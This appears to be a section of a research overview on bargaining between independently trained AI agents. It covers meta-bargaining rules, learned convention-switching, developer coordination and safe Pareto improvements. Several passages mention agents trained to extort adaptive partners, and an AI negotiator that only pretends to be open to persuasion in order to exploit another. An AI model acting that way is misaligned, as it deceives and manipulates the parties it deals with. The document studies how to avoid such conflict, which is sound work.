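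The more principles an agent can choose from, the more useful it is to favour those its partners are likely to hold. An agent that picks uniformly at random each time from ten incompatible principles would clash nine times on average before it matched a partner with one fixed principle. Good information about partners could shorten this search considerably.

Such information can also help a company decide whether its agent should be flexible. In the announcement game, a flexible row agent does better on average than an insistent one if more than a third of the column agents insist, and worse if fewer do. The same threshold applies to the column player. However, other companies can still exploit an agent that adapts to what it expects. If they know that it gives way to common principles, they have a reason to make the principle that favours them more common.

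### Rules for combining principles

Economists studied similar problems well before researchers trained agents on welfare functions. In meta-bargaining, as they call it, each player chooses a bargaining solution, such as Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, and a fixed procedure turns the two choices into an outcome. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit Eric van Damme with first modelling bargainers who hold different notions of fairness.

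In van Damme's procedure, from *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), each player demands the payoff that its chosen bargaining solution would give it. If the demands are incompatible, the procedure rules out every outcome that would give any player more than it demanded. The players then apply their solutions to the remaining outcomes, and the process repeats.

In the version of the concert game where Bach is worth 6 to the row player, the row player chooses the Nash solution and demands 5, while the column player chooses Kalai–Smorodinsky and demands 1.43. These demands are incompatible, so the procedure caps each player's payoff at its demand. The Nash solution does not change when options it had not selected are removed, so the row player still demands 5. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on the most each player could get, so the column player's demand falls to 1.33,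 then to 1.29, and gradually approaches 1.25. The column player gains nothing by choosing Kalai–Smorodinsky, because 1.25 is also its payoff under the Nash solution.

Van Damme proved that, under this procedure, the Nash solution is the only one that is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining game. But the players may choose only among solutions that meet certain axioms. One axiom is that rescaling a player's payoffs must not change which outcome the solution selects. This axiom rules out the utilitarian and egalitarian functions, so the theorem does not apply to a dispute between them.

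Changing the procedure also changes which solution wins. A modification by the economist Youngsub Chun favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, according to a review of *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003). That paper presents an improved procedure with the same winner. In *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, Naeve-Steinweg (1997) found another modification under which only the egalitarian solution is an equilibrium in every game. Two companies that know these results could argue about the procedure instead of the principle, with the same interests at stake.

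Stastny and colleagues allow for this kind of regress in their definition of norms. A higher-order norm tells agents how to choose among ordinary norms, and agents can disagree about higher-order norms too.

### Learning when to switch

People specify the fairness principles in amTFT(W) and the procedure for switching between them. Stastny and colleagues called for methods that learn more of this behaviour. Later researchers have trained agents to adapt to different partners, but so far in games that do not involve choosing between rival fairness principles.

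*ConventionPlay* comes closest to learning what amTFT(W) does. First, self-play produces agents that each follow one convention. Next, training against selected groups of those agents produces partners that can follow several conventions, but not all. Finally, a new agent trains with both kinds of partner and has to find out which conventions each partner can follow, then lead it to the best of them. A partner's limited range of conventions plays the same role as the set W.

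The trained agents learned to test their partners. In a repeated matching game, they tried other options for three to six rounds before giving in to a partner with a fixed convention, while agents trained with most other methods gave in within one to three. When some conventions gave higher rewards than others, this persistence lowered the agents' rewards by up to 5% with fixed partners but raised them by 10% to 50% with adaptable ones.

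Flexibility can also cause deadlock. In one test game, a simulated manufacturing task, agents trained by other methods often waited for an adaptable partner to commit first, while the partner waited for them. In the version where every convention had a different value, *ConventionPlay* agents scored 54% of the maximum with adaptable partners, compared with 14% for the best of the other methods.

All these games give both players the same reward, so the same convention is best for both. In the concert game, a row agent trained this way would presumably steer towards Bach and a column agent towards Stravinsky. Each would learn to test whether the other would switch, and two such agents might test each other for a long time. The published tests did not pair *ConventionPlay* agents with one another.

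In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players do have conflicting interests. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple policies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents did not know which kind of opponent they faced, so they learned to work it out from the opponent's moves and adapt within a single game.

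That ability made the agents exploitable. When Weis and colleagues froze one adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it, the new agent learned to extort it, pushing it to cooperate while keeping a larger share of the reward. But when two of these extortionate agents trained together, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that trained with the full mixture of opponents also ended up cooperating, but agents defected if they trained without the simple policies or were told whom they were playing.

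Exploitability can therefore help produce cooperation, as it did here, but this depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent earns more when its partner cooperates, so pressure from both sides leads to mutual cooperation. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the two agents would push each other toward different outcomes, as the LOLA agents did. Weis and colleagues did not test such a game.

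Stastny and colleagues suggest, more ambitiously, training agents that can discuss which principle to use. The agents might debate the axioms behind each bargaining solution, such as whether rescaling one player's payoffs should matter. This could settle a sincere disagreement, especially if one company had never considered the other's argument. But a company could train its agent to argue for whichever axioms favoured it and never to be persuaded. That agent would have the same advantage over an open-minded agent as an insistent player has over a flexible one.

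*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a research agenda, proposes that agents built on language models could make commitments to each other based on shared values. It leaves open how to formalise these commitments so that they guarantee cooperation, and how to assess the integrity of an AI negotiator. The second question matters because an agent that only pretends to be open to persuasion could exploit one that is.

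## What developers can arrange before their agents meet

Agents would not need to debate principles if their companies had already agreed on one. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the companies could do this with a single email proposing that both agents maximise the total payoff. Each company could work out that this means always choosing Bach, and watch a few rounds to check that its agent does so. As shown earlier, agents trained separately on this principle nearly always matched.

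In a long game, agents can share a principle and still learn incompatible conventions. Training can also fail to produce the intended behavior, as it did in the utilitarian runs where agents learned to choose Stravinsky. To rule out every mismatch, the companies might have to share their training environments and network designs, or even train the agents together. Stastny and colleagues expected such full coordination to become intractable as systems grew more complex, and called for research into less demanding methods that would provide most of the benefit.

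### Agreeing on how to train

A trained network has no line of code that states its principle of fairness, so companies cannot compare principles directly. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, suggests that companies instead agree on what shapes the network, which could include the rewards, the training environments, the instructions for people who rate the agent's bargaining, or written guidelines for the agent itself. Two companies could also build one joint system to act for both, which would remove the need for bargaining between agents but would probably take more work to organise.

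Torges argues that developers can reach an agreement more easily than their agents can because developers know less about who would benefit from it. Suppose two companies will play the concert game but don't yet know which will be the row player. If a company thinks it will be the row player with probability p, always choosing Bach is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p, while always choosing Stravinsky is worth 2 in either role. Both companies therefore prefer Bach if each puts its chance of being the row player above one third. A company that is 90% sure it will be the column player prefers Stravinsky, so the conflict returns.

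This is a reason to agree early, but developers may not notice the problem until late, since tests in self-play do not reveal it. Torges thinks they could still make their agents compatible by trial and error, adjusting later versions after early ones interacted badly. That would require the early failures to do little damage and the later versions to behave similarly.

Rivalry also makes agreement harder. If one company releases its agent well before the other, the second can adapt to it, but in a close race both may choose their training methods before seeing the other's. Companies that release new versions repeatedly may each hold out, hoping the other will give way. Torges suggests tournaments between different companies' agents, or a requirement to test new agents against existing ones. Such tests would expose clashes before deployment, but a testing requirement could encourage companies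 to rush, because later agents would have to adapt to the earliest one. Competition law may also restrict what rivals can agree on, as it does for pricing algorithms.

### Different models of the same situation

Two companies can adopt the same welfare function, apply it correctly and still train incompatible agents. Suppose both want the highest total payoff, but they have estimated the payoffs from different data. The row player's company estimates that Bach is worth 4 to the row player, while the column player's company estimates 2.5. Bach's total payoff is then 5 by the first estimate and 3.5 by the second, compared with 4 for Stravinsky. The row player's company therefore trains its agent to choose Bach, and the column player's company trains its agent to choose Stravinsky.

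*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) studies a version of Chicken in which each agent sees the payoffs with random errors. Both agents use the same welfare function, aiming for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, yet they crash a quarter of the time. By the same reasoning, both swerve another quarter of the time. Clifton proposes that the agents report their payoff estimates to each other, average them and apply the welfare function to the averages.

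In the concert example, the average estimate of the row player's payoff from Bach is 3.25. This gives Bach a total of 4.25, so both agents would choose it. But the column player's company could report an estimate of 1.9 instead of 2.5. The average would then fall to 2.95 and Bach's total to 3.95, just below Stravinsky's.

Clifton's agents discourage such lies by refusing to average reports that are too far apart. But honest estimates can also be far apart, so the agents will sometimes fail to agree on a model. The companies must also choose a way to combine the estimates and a welfare function to apply to them, so they still have to solve part of the original problem.

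### Improvements that do not require agreement on fairness

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) note in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that companies may be unable to agree on any outcome if each is optimistic about what will happen without an agreement. In the concert game, the row player's company may expect a payoff of 4 because it thinks the column player will give in, while the column player's company expects a payoff of 2 because it thinks the row player will. An agreement would have to give them at least 6 in total to satisfy both, but the most they can get is 5. Even if the companies could pay each other, no agreement would satisfy both.

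A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem. It is a change to how the agents play that leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been without it, however the agents would otherwise have played. The companies therefore don't need to agree on what would have happened or on what would be fair. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for people who delegate a game to representatives.

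DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two parties that would go to war over a territory. If they instead held a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equaled its chance of winning the war, both would avoid the harm of fighting.

### Renegotiation between programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues studied players that submit computer programs which can read each other's code. Their simplest renegotiation program works as follows:

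1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it plays its usual strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs played their usual strategies.
3. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they play that instead. Otherwise, they keep to their usual strategies.

Two programs may propose different improvements, which brings back the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list a set of acceptable outcomes, and a fixed rule picks an efficient one from those on both lists. A program can change its list according to the other program's code, so it can accept a modest outcome with a stubborn partner without settling for that outcome with a more generous partner.

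DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, companies would have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each player at least its lowest payoff among all efficient outcomes. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the efficient outcomes range from (4, 1) to (2, 2), so the row player is guaranteed at least 2 and the column player at least 1.

Suppose the row agent's usual strategy is to insist on Bach and the column agent's is to insist on Stravinsky, which gives (0, 0). To secure the guarantee, each agent adds the following outcomes to its list:

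| | Row player's payoff | Column player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent accepts | 2 to 4 | 1 |
| Column agent accepts | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Both accept | 2 | 1 |

The only outcome that both accept is (2, 1). The agents can reach it with the three-round cycle described earlier, but they would have to go to different concerts on purpose in one of the rounds. This odd requirement arises because there are only two concerts. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' own example, two agents choose among three meeting times worth (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1). The guaranteed payoffs there are 1 each, and the agents can get them by choosing the third time.

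### Why some surplus is still lost

The agents add only cautious outcomes so that neither player gains by insisting, as under the earlier rule for partial concessions. If the row agent also accepted (3, 1.5), a column agent that would otherwise have given in could hold out for 1.5, and the row player would lose 1. The agents still waste a third of the rounds because of this caution.

Here (2, 1) is a minimum, whereas earlier it was the upper limit for two insistent agents. The two bounds are equal because in both cases a player gets no more by insisting than by giving in. Agents that accept more outcomes can do better. For example, if the row agent also accepts (2, 2), the two can meet at Stravinsky every time.

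More rounds of renegotiation do not guarantee a better result. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that if each player expects a generous offer from the other in the last round, both may make only tiny concessions until then and finish barely above the minimum.

The value of the guarantee depends on the game. In the Nash demand game, an outcome where one player takes everything is efficient, so each player's lowest efficient payoff is zero, the same as with no deal. The guarantee is most useful when failing to agree is worse than complete surrender, as it could be if the result is a destructive war.

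### What the guarantee assumes

Each player must be certain that the other's program will not treat their own program worse for renegotiating, but they do not need correct beliefs about which program the other will submit. A program that never renegotiates must respond to a renegotiating program as it would to that program's usual strategy, and one that does renegotiate must not remove outcomes from its own list because the other program has added the cautious ones described above.

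The proof also assumes that players submit their programs independently and renegotiate when they expect to do equally well with or without renegotiation. They must use the same rule for picking from the shared outcomes, though DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing this rule is a pure coordination problem. Both players must also know all the payoffs, so companies with different models of the situation would first have to resolve that disagreement.

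In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni acknowledged a flaw in the method. The program that secures the guarantee offers the minimum to any partner that renegotiates, however hard that partner bargains. Suppose the column player's company would have accepted Bach and a payoff of 1 because it feared getting nothing. If it can count on 1 anyway, it can insist on Stravinsky without risk. The row player then gets 2 instead of 4.

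One possible fix is to offer the minimum only to partners that do not bargain harder because of the offer. DiGiovanni thought this looked straightforward but had not yet formally confirmed that it worked. Even if it does, companies may worry that others will exploit an agent that responds to the details of other agents' code. They may therefore build agents that respond only to a simple fact, such as whether the other agent renegotiates at all, and such agents could bargain harder with every partner that renegotiates.

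### Can trained networks meet these conditions?

DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a program can read another's code exactly and recognise whether it follows the renegotiation procedure. Anyone with a copy of a trained network can inspect its weights, but cannot read its strategy from them. Companies could partly solve this problem by writing the renegotiation procedure as a short conventional program and using the network only for the usual strategy. A neutral server could then read the short programs and run the two networks against each other to see whether they clash.

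Running a company's finished network would show how much it demands, but not whether the company had trained it to demand more in the expectation that renegotiation would limit the damage from incompatible demands. DiGiovanni describes an agent that demands 60% whether or not its partner renegotiates, but that would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the partner would not renegotiate.

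The companies must also be unable to replace their programs after submitting them. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions on a blockchain, could make some commitments binding. But commitments can also cause clashes if they take time to verify. Two agents may each commit to demanding 60% before either learns what the other has done, like Schelling's bargainers whose signed offers cross in the post.

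Some safe Pareto improvements do not require readable code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards, including promises not to use certain actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's method lets agents choose as usual, but their principals commit beforehand to turn each pair of choices into other actions and payments. In their version of Chicken, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and itself nothing. The commitments change the payoffs as follows:

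| Agents' choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs with commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If player 1 dares and player 2 swerves, for example, player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3. If both dare, a shared random draw makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, which halves all the differences between payoffs, so the agents have no reason to choose differently. Two companies could use this method with agents they had already trained if a contract could enforce the actions and payments.

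The method achieves less in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. Bach already gives the highest possible total, so its payoffs must stay at (4, 1). The column player must get at least 2 from Stravinsky, and to keep its incentives in proportion, its payoff from a clash cannot rise above zero. At best, a clash would give the row player 2 and the column player nothing.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated games and found that payments made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common and more valuable. They did not test trained agents, and DiGiovanni and colleagues' results are mathematical proofs, so it is uncertain how real agents would handle such arrangements. DiGiovanni found that the language models available in early 2026 were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material, though newer models may do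 better.
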